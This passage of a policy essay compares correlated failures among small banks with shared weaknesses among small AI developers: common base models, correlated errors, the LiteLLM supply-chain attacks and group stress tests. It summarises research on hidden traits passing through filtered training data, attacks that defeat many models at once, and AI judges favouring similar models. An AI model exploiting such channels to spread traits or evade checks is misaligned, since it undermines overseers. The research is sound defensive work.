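| Collapse in Florida | 5% | $1.35 | $1.20 |

Splitting the loans never pays more, and it costs the bank 15 cents on the dollar if Florida collapses, because the government won't rescue one unlucky bank. So the bank lends only in New York like the others, and this holds even if every bank is small.

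The example has another stable outcome, though, in which every bank splits its loans. No more than 20 per cent of mortgages can then fail, so no rescue ever comes, and each bank does best by continuing to split. The prospect of a rescue therefore makes crowding possible but not certain.

Banks can also become alike when each tries to be careful. A bank that sells its local mortgages and buys a share of a national pool spreads its risk, but when all banks do this, they end up holding much the same loans. Chari and Phelan conclude that regulators should test how the whole banking system would cope with a shock, as well as how each bank would.

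Dávila and Walther (2019), in *Does Size Matter?*, accept that ten failed banks of size one can create as much pressure for a rescue as one failed bank of size ten. But they find that large and small banks differ earlier, when deciding how much to borrow. A large bank borrows more because it knows its debts will affect the size of the government's rescue. A small bank cannot affect the rescue by itself, but it can see that a large bank's borrowing makes a generous rescue more likely, which makes the small bank's borrowing safer too. Small banks therefore borrow more when there are large banks around, which encourages the large banks to borrow even more.

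In an earlier version of the paper, Dávila and Walther (2017) estimated this effect for the United States. If the five largest banks' share of all bank assets rose from 50 to 70 per cent, debts across the system would rise from 90.1 to 93.6 per cent of assets. The cushion that absorbs losses would shrink by about a third, from 9.9 to 6.4 per cent. The estimate describes what the incentive could do if no regulation restrained the largest banks, not what would happen under current capital rules.

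The paper finds that if the government limits borrowing directly, the best limit is the same for large and small banks. If the government taxes borrowing instead, the paper recommends that large banks pay about 0.4 per cent more on each dollar of debt, because they have more to gain from borrowing too much.

Breaking up the largest banks could therefore make small banks somewhat safer by removing a reason to borrow, but the small banks could still all lend to the same property developers. Dávila and Walther's model does not address the choice of whom to lend to, since all its banks earn the same return on their assets, apart from chance differences in some versions.

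### The American record

*Too Many to Fail* (Kress and Turk, 2020) uses American history to argue against relaxing the rules for community banks, local lenders that generally have less than $10 billion in assets. Kress and Turk write that every American banking crisis before 2008 consisted entirely of many small banks failing at once. The crises before the 1970s are weaker evidence than they seem, because the country had few large banks until then. About 9,000 banks failed in the 1930s, but nobody can say how a system with a few very large banks would have done.

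The savings and loan crisis of the 1980s is better evidence, because large banks existed by then. Savings and loan associations, also called thrifts, took deposits and made home loans. Kress and Turk count about 1,300 failed thrifts and 3,000 failed banks. Continental Illinois, a very large bank, also got into trouble in 1984, with little lasting effect on the economy.

Kress and Turk's figure of $360 billion for the cost of the crisis looks too high. Ely's *Savings and Loan Crisis* puts the direct cost of the thrift failures to taxpayers at $124 billion by the end of 2004, plus about $30 billion charged to healthy thrifts and banks. Kress and Turk also count the failed commercial banks, but those cost too little to explain a gap of about $200 billion. Published figures have long varied, and Curry and Shibut's *The Cost of the Savings and Loan Crisis* found them ranging from less than $100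 billion to $500 billion.

Between 2008 and 2013, 489 banks failed, and all but nine were community banks. The 480 community banks cost the deposit insurance fund about $47 billion, or an average of $98 million each. The other nine cost about $25 billion, or $2.8 billion each. Each community bank failure cost far less on average than a larger one, but together they made up almost two thirds of the total cost.

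These small banks failed after losses on commercial property and construction loans, whereas the giants lost money mainly on home mortgages and securities based on them. Wall Street's troubles therefore don't fully explain the small banks' failures. Kress and Turk go further and claim that the community banks would have failed in similar numbers even if every giant had stayed sound. That is hard to establish, because the giants' troubles deepened the recession, and a deeper recession empties more shops and offices, which adds to losses on commercial property loans.

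Small banks are also alike for a simpler reason than hope of a rescue. Community banks lend to farms, small businesses and property developers because those are the customers they know. Many also rely on large depositors who withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble, and some have a few owners who pay themselves special dividends when they expect losses. If banks are alike for these reasons, changing the rescue policy will not make them very different, so someone has to watch for the weaknesses they share.

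Kress and Turk fear that the opposite is happening, partly because many small banks can now use the high leverage ratio instead of risk-based capital rules. That ratio requires the same capital against government bonds as against loans to build shopping centres, so it doesn't discourage small banks from all making the shopping-centre loans.

### Leaving insolvent banks open

Thrifts had made long home loans at fixed interest rates. When rates rose around 1980, they had to pay savers more than their borrowers were paying them, and hundreds became insolvent for the same reason. According to FDIC's *The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking*, 415 insolvent thrifts with $220 billion in assets were still open at the end of 1982. The cost of dealing with failures then rose steeply:

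| Year | Failures | Assets of the failed thrifts | Estimated cost | Cost as a share of assets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | 73 | $22.2 billion | $1.5 billion | 7% |
| 1984 | 26 | $5.6 billion | $0.9 billion | 16% |
| 1986 | 65 | $17.6 billion | $9.1 billion | 52% |
| 1988 | 190 | $98.1 billion | $46.7 billion | 48% |

Delay probably caused much of the increase. The owners of an insolvent thrift have nothing left to lose, so a reckless loan is attractive to them. If it pays off, they keep the thrift, and if it doesn't, the deposit insurer takes the loss. Savers keep supplying money because their deposits are insured. Falling property prices in some states also raised the cost, so the table doesn't measure the effect of delay alone.

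The insurer could not have closed all these thrifts promptly because it had run out of money. *Closing Troubled Financial Institutions* (1990) reports that the insurer was $75 billion short by the end of 1988. This is a simpler kind of shortage than the one in Acharya and Yorulmazer's model, where the buyers' cash runs out first.

Brown and Dinç, in *Too Many to Fail?*, looked for the same behaviour in 21 emerging economies, following the ten largest banks in each from 1994 to 2000. Governments took over or closed 40 of the 164 privately owned banks, and kept 34 of those 40 running.

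Governments were slower to take over or close a bank when the country's other banks were weak. The rate at which they did so was 15 to 40 per cent higher when the health of the other banks was in the top quarter of the range than when it was in the bottom quarter. The result held after Brown and Dinç allowed for financial crises, economic conditions and the size of the bank. The delay was greater when the government had a large budget deficit, which suggests that some governments could not afford to act.

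This is good evidence that regulators hesitate when many banks are in trouble, but it comes from each country's largest banks, and the effect was stronger for the larger ones among them. It doesn't show that regulators are more patient with small banks than with large ones, or that any bank copied its neighbours in the hope of being treated patiently.

### The failures of March 2023

Silicon Valley Bank was fairly large, with about $200 billion in assets, but it was below the $250 billion at which American law automatically applied the stricter standards. It failed on 10 March 2023, and Signature Bank in New York failed two days later. Both relied on depositors who held far more than the insured limit of $250,000 and could withdraw their money within hours. The government protected all deposits at both banks but let the shareholders lose their money, which removes S for the owners. But large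 depositors who expect such protection have less reason to avoid a risky bank, so the bank can still borrow too cheaply.

According to the law firm DLA Piper (2023), the Federal Reserve adjusted its requirements in 2019 for large banks below the top tier, after Congress raised that threshold in 2018. A bank like Silicon Valley Bank then faced the Federal Reserve's stress tests every two years instead of every year. It also did not have to meet the full liquidity coverage ratio, which requires banks to hold enough cash and saleable assets to survive 30 days of heavy withdrawals.

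Official reviews disagree about how much this mattered. Seven weeks after the failure, the Federal Reserve (2023) named four causes: the bank's managers had neglected its risks, supervisors had underestimated its weaknesses, supervisors had been slow to force repairs, and the relaxed rules and a gentler supervisory policy had made supervision harder. Michael Barr, who led the review, told the Senate that the bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed, three times as many as similar banks, and blamed a culture of gathering evidence and seeking consensus (Barr, 2023). But the Federal Reserve conceded that stricter rules "may not have prevented" the failure, though they would probably have made the bank more resilient (regreport.info, *Bank’s board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB*, 2023).

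The Federal Reserve's inspector general put less blame on the relaxed rules. According to *Silicon Valley Bank failure* (2023), the law firm Davis Polk's reading of the inspector general's report, the inspector general blamed them for weaker supervision only for the period when the bank had between $50 billion and $100 billion in assets.

The first results of a further review, by the consulting firm Starling, attribute SVB's failure partly to a "culture of risk aversion" among supervisors and not to deregulation, according to Law360's *Fed 'Risk Aversion' Contributed To SVB's Failure, Report Says*. Bowman (2026) announced these results in September in *Speech by Vice Chair for Supervision Bowman on initial findings*. So far Starling has mainly reassessed three earlier government reviews, and Campbell (2026), in *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later*, expects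 new material to follow.

Neither side is neutral. Barr, who led the first review, was calling for tougher rules when he published it. Michelle Bowman, who commissioned the new one, had voted for the 2019 changes. In a June letter to her, senators wrote that Starling appeared to have close ties to Randal Quarles, who designed those changes (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). All the reviews found that supervisors failed to get known problems fixed in time. Tougher rules might have made the bank sturdier, but the evidence doesn't show that they would have saved it.

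The stronger criticism of the size threshold is that Silicon Valley Bank's failure endangered other banks. Barr wrote that contagion from the failure "posed systemic consequences not contemplated by the Federal Reserve's tailoring framework", according to Blockworks' *Supervision Board Says Fed Dropped the Ball on SVB Oversight*. The rules had treated a bank of SVB's size as much less dangerous than the largest banks. Within three days, the government was protecting SVB's uninsured depositors to stop the panic from spreading.

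### Why most small failures cost little

Similar numbers of failures can have very different costs, which weakens the reply from defenders of lighter rules that small banks fail all the time and hardly anyone notices. In 1987, 203 American commercial banks closed or needed help, at a cost of about $3 billion, or roughly $15 million each, according to GAO's *Failed Financial Institutions* (1989). In 1988, the thrift insurer spent twelve times as much on 222 thrifts, $37 billion or about $167 million each, and left another 350 insolvent thrifts open.

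The reply is right about ordinary years, when another bank usually buys a small bank that fails and customers may notice little change. Federal Reserve staff found that even several small bank failures seem to slow the economy less than the failure of one giant bank with the same total deposits.

Expensive episodes differ from cheaper ones in three ways that a count of failures doesn't show. The same bad bet ruins many banks, so their losses come at the same time. The healthy banks have too little money to buy the failed ones, often because they made a milder version of the same bet. The authorities, short of buyers and funds, leave insolvent banks open while their losses grow. The years 2008 to 2013 fall between the two. The deposit insurance fund went from a surplus of $52.8 billion to a deficit of $20.9 billion in under two years, but the government kept closing failed banks, and the industry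 later refilled the fund through its premiums.

Kress and Turk argue that the insurance fund's losses understate the damage, because small firms lost lenders who knew them and larger banks did not replace those lenders. This probably slowed the recovery, but it is uncertain by how much, since many firms also wanted to borrow less during the recession.

They recommend regular stress tests of community banks as a group. Supervisors could take the accounts that small banks already file, assume that commercial property loses 30 per cent of its value, and count how many banks would fail at once. Comparing those banks' assets with the spare capital of the survivors would show whether enough buyers would be left. Small banks would have no extra forms to fill in, and the tests could reveal a dangerous concentration even if each bank looked sound by itself.

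## Whether many similar small AI developers pose the same danger

Small banks can do as much damage as one very large bank if they hold similar loans, fail together, leave too few healthy banks to buy them, and expect a government rescue when enough of them are in trouble. Small AI developers are probably at least as similar to one another as small banks are. The other parts of the mechanism are weaker in AI, and for some kinds of harm it is safer if developers fail together.

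### What small developers share

Unlike small banks, which are alike because they have similar customers, small AI developers are alike because they have the same suppliers. Suppose one start-up sells a tool for reading X-rays, another a legal assistant and a third a maths tutor. They may all have fine-tuned the same open-weight model with the same free software, on computers rented from the same cloud company. If the base model has a flaw or an attacker gets into the software, all three are affected at once. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several systems fail together because they share a component, a supplier or a flaw.

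Developers may not know which models they have in common. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) puts the number of models on Hugging Face at more than two million and cites research showing that dependencies between models are often implicit and poorly tracked. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a fault in one widely used model can spread to every application that depends on it, across health care, finance and education.

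A shared flaw hurts some firms more than others. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) gives the example of several insurers using a model that misjudges one type of building. An insurer that covers few such buildings would lose little. Developers that share a component therefore fail together only if they also use it in similar ways.

### Copying without the hope of a rescue

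In the model by Acharya and Yorulmazer, banks copy one another partly because they hope the government will rescue them as a group. Small AI developers have little reason to hope for such a rescue. A government that insures deposits has to find money when a bank fails, but nobody insures the customers of a chatbot company, and most of them could switch to a competitor. Money also wouldn't undo the harm if a developer's model had helped someone commit a terrorist attack. A legislature might limit damages if one flaw exposed hundreds of developers to ruinous lawsuits, but the limit would matter little to a developer that couldn't pay the damages anyway.

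AI developers build on the same open models because fine-tuning one costs far less than training a model from scratch. Governments can discourage banks from copying one another by making rescues less generous, but an AI start-up that expects no rescue will still build on the same open model to save money.

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, show that firms may adopt a shared algorithm even when this leaves all of them worse off. In their model, two firms each hire one person. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a more accurate ranking from a common algorithm. The firms choose in random order, so if both use the algorithm, the second firm gets the algorithm's second choice. An independent ranking might have found a good candidate whom the algorithm underrated. With invented figures, the average value of a firm's new employee might be:

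| | Competitor ranks candidates itself | Competitor uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm ranks candidates itself | 7.5 | 7.0 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 8.25 | 7.25 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its competitor does, so both adopt it and get 7.25, although both would have got 7.5 without it. Such cases don't require a crisis or sudden shock, and Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that they exist for any level of human accuracy under fairly general conditions.

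The proof shows that this can happen, but not that it is common or does much harm. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. Both papers are about the quality of new employees, so neither estimates the danger from unsafe models. But the same incentive probably applies to AI developers, since a start-up choosing the best available base model has no reason to consider how many others have chosen it.

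### Different models with the same mistakes

Developers could still fail separately if they used different base models with different weaknesses. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested this with two large sets of multiple-choice answers and a set of ratings that models gave to job applicants. For each pair of models, it measured how often they chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong.

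| Source of answers | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Stanford's Helm leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Random guessing is a low standard of comparison, because many exam questions include one tempting wrong answer that two people who studied separately might both choose. But tempting answers don't explain why models from the same company, or with the same basic design, agreed more than other pairs. On Helm, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models, though an undisclosed shared component would explain the match.

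More accurate models also agreed more often in their mistakes, even when they came from different companies. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same pattern among 130 models. Good models agree often simply because they are often right, so the researchers corrected for this:

similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

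In a simple version of this measure, two models agree on a question if both are right or both are wrong. Two models that are each right 90 per cent of the time would agree on 82 per cent of questions if their errors were unrelated. If they agree on 91 per cent, which is halfway from 82 to 100, their similarity is 0.5. Goel and colleagues used a version that also counts two different wrong answers as disagreement and accounts for how confident each model is. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy, compared each model with those from other developers in its group, and found that similarity was higher among the more accurate models.

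Multiple-choice mistakes are a rough guide to safety failures, and the models in both studies are now old. A more recent study of AI trading agents, *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), found that two strong models from different companies behaved more alike than two weak models from the same company. When the agents received adversarial information, the market's tracking error was five to seven times as large as in a baseline without the AI agents.

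Some figures overstate how similar models are. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions. It calculates each error by subtracting the outcome (1 or 0) from the forecast, so two forecasters who answered "50 per cent" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, even if all they shared was ignorance of the outcomes.

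Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring by up to 20 firms that each interviewed a quarter of the applicants. With 20 firms choosing at random, only 0.3 per cent of applicants would have received no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent received none. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuited to the job, since every firm used the same job description. But a good applicant whom one model underrates may have less chance with the other firms than their number suggests.

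Shared mistakes could also weaken safety checks. Goel and colleagues found that models acting as judges gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after accounting for accuracy. A small developer that can't afford human testers may use another company's model to check its own, and both models may overlook the same problems.

### Traits that pass through training data

Training one model on another's output can make them alike in ways that are hard to see in the data. Cloud and colleagues demonstrated this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. They prompted a "teacher" model to favour a particular animal, such as owls, and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They discarded any answer that contained anything but numbers, then trained a "student" copy of the same base model on the rest. The student often named the same animal as its favourite.

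The effect depends on how developers train the student. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) described it as fragile, because it usually disappeared when the student's opening instructions differed between training and testing. It also appeared only with LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of adjustments and leaves the base model unchanged.

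Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) have since corrected part of this account in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. They tuned the learning rate (how far each training step changes the model) separately for each size of adjustment. After training on about 25,800 number lists from a cat-loving teacher, a student with the smallest adjustments named the cat as its favourite animal 87 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for a fully retrained student, which needed far more data to pick up the preference. The cheap method that suits small developers therefore passed on the hidden trait most strongly.

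A shared base model makes a large difference. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained many students under different settings and compared them with control students whose teachers had no special preference. The results for one family of small models were:

| What teacher and student had in common | Students that beat every control | Median rise in the trait among those students |
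|---|---|---|
| The same model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Starting weights, but not the order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of training data, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Traits can therefore pass between models that started differently, but the effect is usually tiny. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between the OLMo and Qwen models in either direction.

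Students can pick up abilities as well as preferences. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher trained to count letters answered ordinary instructions, and a student with the same base model learned from those answers. The student's accuracy at counting letters rose from about 27 per cent to 59.8 per cent. A student with a different base model scored 9.5 per cent, almost the same as its control.

A love of cats is harmless, but a hidden bad tendency might spread in the same way from one model to hundreds of fine-tuned versions of the same base model, and filtering the training data could fail to remove it. These experiments show that traits can spread this way, but not that dangerous ones have done so between commercial products.

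Training on another model's output can also spread vulnerability to attack. In *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026) measured how many different attacks it took to defeat every model in a group. For eight models from five developers, the average fell from 5.4 attacks to 4.1 after all eight had trained on output from DeepSeek's R1, and to 3.8 after further training on output from a Claude model. In a separate group of ten small models, joint resistance fell by 15 per cent but individual resistance by only 5 per cent, so a regulator that tested the models one at a time would have missed most of the change.

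### The attacks on LiteLLM

LiteLLM is free software that connects applications to AI services from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Developers were downloading it more than 95 million times a month when hackers inserted malicious code on 24 March 2026, according to *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*. The code stole passwords and access keys.

The hackers reached LiteLLM by first compromising Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's build system installed automatically. The malicious versions of LiteLLM were available for only 40 minutes, but SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026) reports an estimate that they exposed about 2,500 organisations. The security company behind the estimate reconstructed it after the event and says it needs independent verification.

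One confirmed victim was Mercor, a start-up that supplies training data to Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. It said it was "one of thousands of companies" affected, according to *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026). Unconfirmed reports suggested that the breach might have exposed information about its customers' secret projects. If so, a weakness in a scanner affected some of the largest AI laboratories through two smaller suppliers.

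*Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that an attacker distributed another malicious version of LiteLLM in October, using an access key that LiteLLM had accidentally published in May. LiteLLM had removed the file containing the key but never cancelled the key. Users downloaded the malicious version about 49,000 times in roughly two hours. By 26 October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach from this second attack.

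These incidents are much better evidence of shared exposure than of shared harm. One company may account for many downloads. Thieves with thousands of stolen passwords still have to use them one victim at a time, so some victims have time to change them. If a shared flaw made the models themselves behave dangerously, there might be no such delay. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) points out that one compromised component can affect a developer's data, training and customer services at the same time.

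### Two hundred developers

Suppose 200 small developers each have a 0.1 per cent chance of a serious failure in a year. If the failures are independent, then

chance of at least one failure = 1 − 0.999^200 ≈ 18%

chance that all 200 fail = 0.001^200 = 10^−600, or practically zero

Now suppose one shared flaw causes every failure. All the developers fail or none do, so both chances are 0.1 per cent. The expected number of failures is 0.2 a year in either case. Reality is probably somewhere in between, so the middle column below splits each developer's risk equally between its own faults and a shared one:

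| | Independent | Half shared | Entirely shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least one fails | 18% | 9.6% | 0.1% |
| Chance that at least ten fail | About 2 in 100 trillion | 0.05% | 0.1% |
| Chance that all 200 fail | Practically zero | 0.05% | 0.1% |
| Expected number of failures | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

A shared flaw is more dangerous than independent failures if the harm requires many failures at once. Suppose hospitals can manage without nine of their software suppliers but not without ten. Independent failures would almost never cause a crisis, while a shared flaw would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing one each year.

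The reverse is true if a single failure is catastrophic. Suppose each of the 200 models could help a terrorist make a biological weapon if its safeguards failed. The terrorist then needs only one of the 200 sets of safeguards to fail. The yearly chance of a catastrophe is 18 per cent if the safeguards are all different, but 0.1 per cent if they are all the same, because they then hold or fail together.

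For this kind of harm, the main problem is the number of developers. If each developer has a 0.1 per cent chance of failing in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one fails is about 1 per cent with ten developers, 18 per cent with 200 and 63 per cent with 1,000. Each of the 200 developers would have to become 20 times safer to bring their combined risk down to 1 per cent. A regulator that assessed developers separately might exempt all 200 because each one's risk seemed small, and so accept an 18 per cent chance that at least one fails.

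The comparison assumes that sharing a base model or component leaves each developer's own risk unchanged. But a base model from a careful laboratory could lower that risk, and a popular component could raise it by attracting attackers. If a shared flaw added a 0.1 per cent risk to the existing independent risks instead of replacing them, the chance of at least one failure would rise from 18.1 to 18.2 per cent, and the chance that all 200 fail from practically zero to 0.1 per cent.

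### When losses grow faster than failures

Bank failures become much more expensive once the healthy banks run out of money to buy the failed ones. Something similar could happen to services that depend on AI. Suppose the 200 developers have equal numbers of customers, and each has enough spare computing power to take on 10 per cent more customers.

| Developers that fail | Failed developers whose customers the others can absorb | Failed developers whose customers have no service |
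|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 20 | 18 | 2 |
| 40 | 16 | 24 |
| 200 | 0 | 200 |

When the number of failures doubles from 20 to 40, the number of stranded customers rises twelvefold.

AI developers can recover in some ways that banks can't. They can rent more computing power if any is available, and one repair to a shared model may get all of them working again, whereas fixing one bank's loans doesn't fix another's. Open-weight models are harder to repair because each developer has to replace its own copy.

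Many other harms simply add up. If each of 200 chatbots gives bad advice that injures five people, 1,000 people are injured whether the failures come in the same week or over several years. A flaw shared by the chatbots makes the bad years worse but doesn't change the expected number of injuries.

### Who can repair a shared flaw

A flaw that many small developers share often comes from one supplier, though that supplier may not be large:

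| What the developers share | Who could repair it | Would a size threshold cover them? |
|---|---|---|
| A base model | Its developer | Usually if it measures compute, less reliably if it measures revenue |
| Training data from one teacher model | The teacher's developer or whoever published the data | Often for the developer, seldom for the publisher |
| Cloud computing | The cloud company | Yes |
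| A free software tool | The people who maintain it | Often not |
| Similar public data and training methods | Nobody in particular | No |

This is another reason for regulators to put strict duties on base developers, and a reason to extend those duties to other important suppliers. Suppliers should also have to warn their users about flaws they discover later.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) advises legislators to choose thresholds that fit each policy's purpose. For free tools, download counts fit better than revenue, and they would have identified LiteLLM as important well before March. Its maintainers might not be able to afford a yearly audit, so larger companies that rely on such tools, or the state, could pay for one. Some precautions cost almost nothing, such as cancelling a key that has appeared in public.

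Users can protect themselves by waiting a day before installing a routine update. Those who waited would have avoided the malicious versions of LiteLLM in both attacks, provided somebody else had noticed the problem first. Waiting is dangerous when an update fixes a flaw that attackers are already using, so users need a faster way to install urgent security fixes.

A supplier can only warn developers it knows about. If small developers had to name their base model when they registered, officials would know roughly which developers depend on which suppliers. If 150 of the 200 named the same model, officials would know to test that model first.

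### Testing the whole group

Chari and Phelan recommended stress tests of the whole banking system because banks that each look sound may share a weakness. AI models need similar tests. Suppose a supervisor sends 1,000 dangerous requests to the models of all 200 developers, and each model wrongly answers ten of them, a failure rate of 1 per cent. If the models' weaknesses are unrelated, each request is answered by two models on average, and almost none is answered by more than ten. If the models share a weakness, all 200 may answer the same ten requests. The supervisor can distinguish these cases only by comparing which requests each model answered.

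*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that the number of providers or model families can overstate how diverse a group of models is. It recommends comparing how the models behave and checking whether their similarities predict the failures that matter.

Such tests would work best for flaws that somebody already knows how to look for. Leaked results would give attackers a list of flaws to exploit, so the supervisor would have to tell the supplier privately and allow time for repairs before publishing anything.

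### Backups and their limits

A developer can reduce the risk of losing its service by keeping a second model ready. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, reports that most application developers already keep a backup with another provider. Suppose each model has a chance a of failing on its own, and there is a chance s that a shared flaw disables all of them. With k models,

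chance of losing the service ≈ s + a^k

Suppose each model has a 1 per cent chance of failing on its own, and something all the models share has a 0.05 per cent chance of failing. The chance of losing the service is then 1.05 per cent with one model and 0.06 per cent with two. A third barely helps because the shared 0.05 per cent remains. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) reaches the same conclusion using more elaborate mathematical models, illustrated with invented figures. The shared part can also be somewhere unexpected, since a developer with backups from two AI companies might connect to both through the same software, such as LiteLLM.

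Combining several models' answers improves reliability less when the models tend to make the same mistakes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a study by Nogueira and colleagues that compared programs written by twelve models for 224 problems. Programs from different models failed the same tests far more often than chance would predict. A majority vote among five programs achieved less than half the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. For example, if each program were wrong 10 per cent of the time, a majority of five independent programs would be wrong in only 0.9 per cent of cases. With less than half that improvement, the majority would still be wrong in more than 5 per cent of cases.

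A government could also pay for more base models so that small developers have a real choice. This would help keep hospitals and banks running, provided tests showed that the new models failed in different ways. It could be harmful where one failure is enough to cause a catastrophe, because each additional model that could help make a weapon would need effective safeguards.
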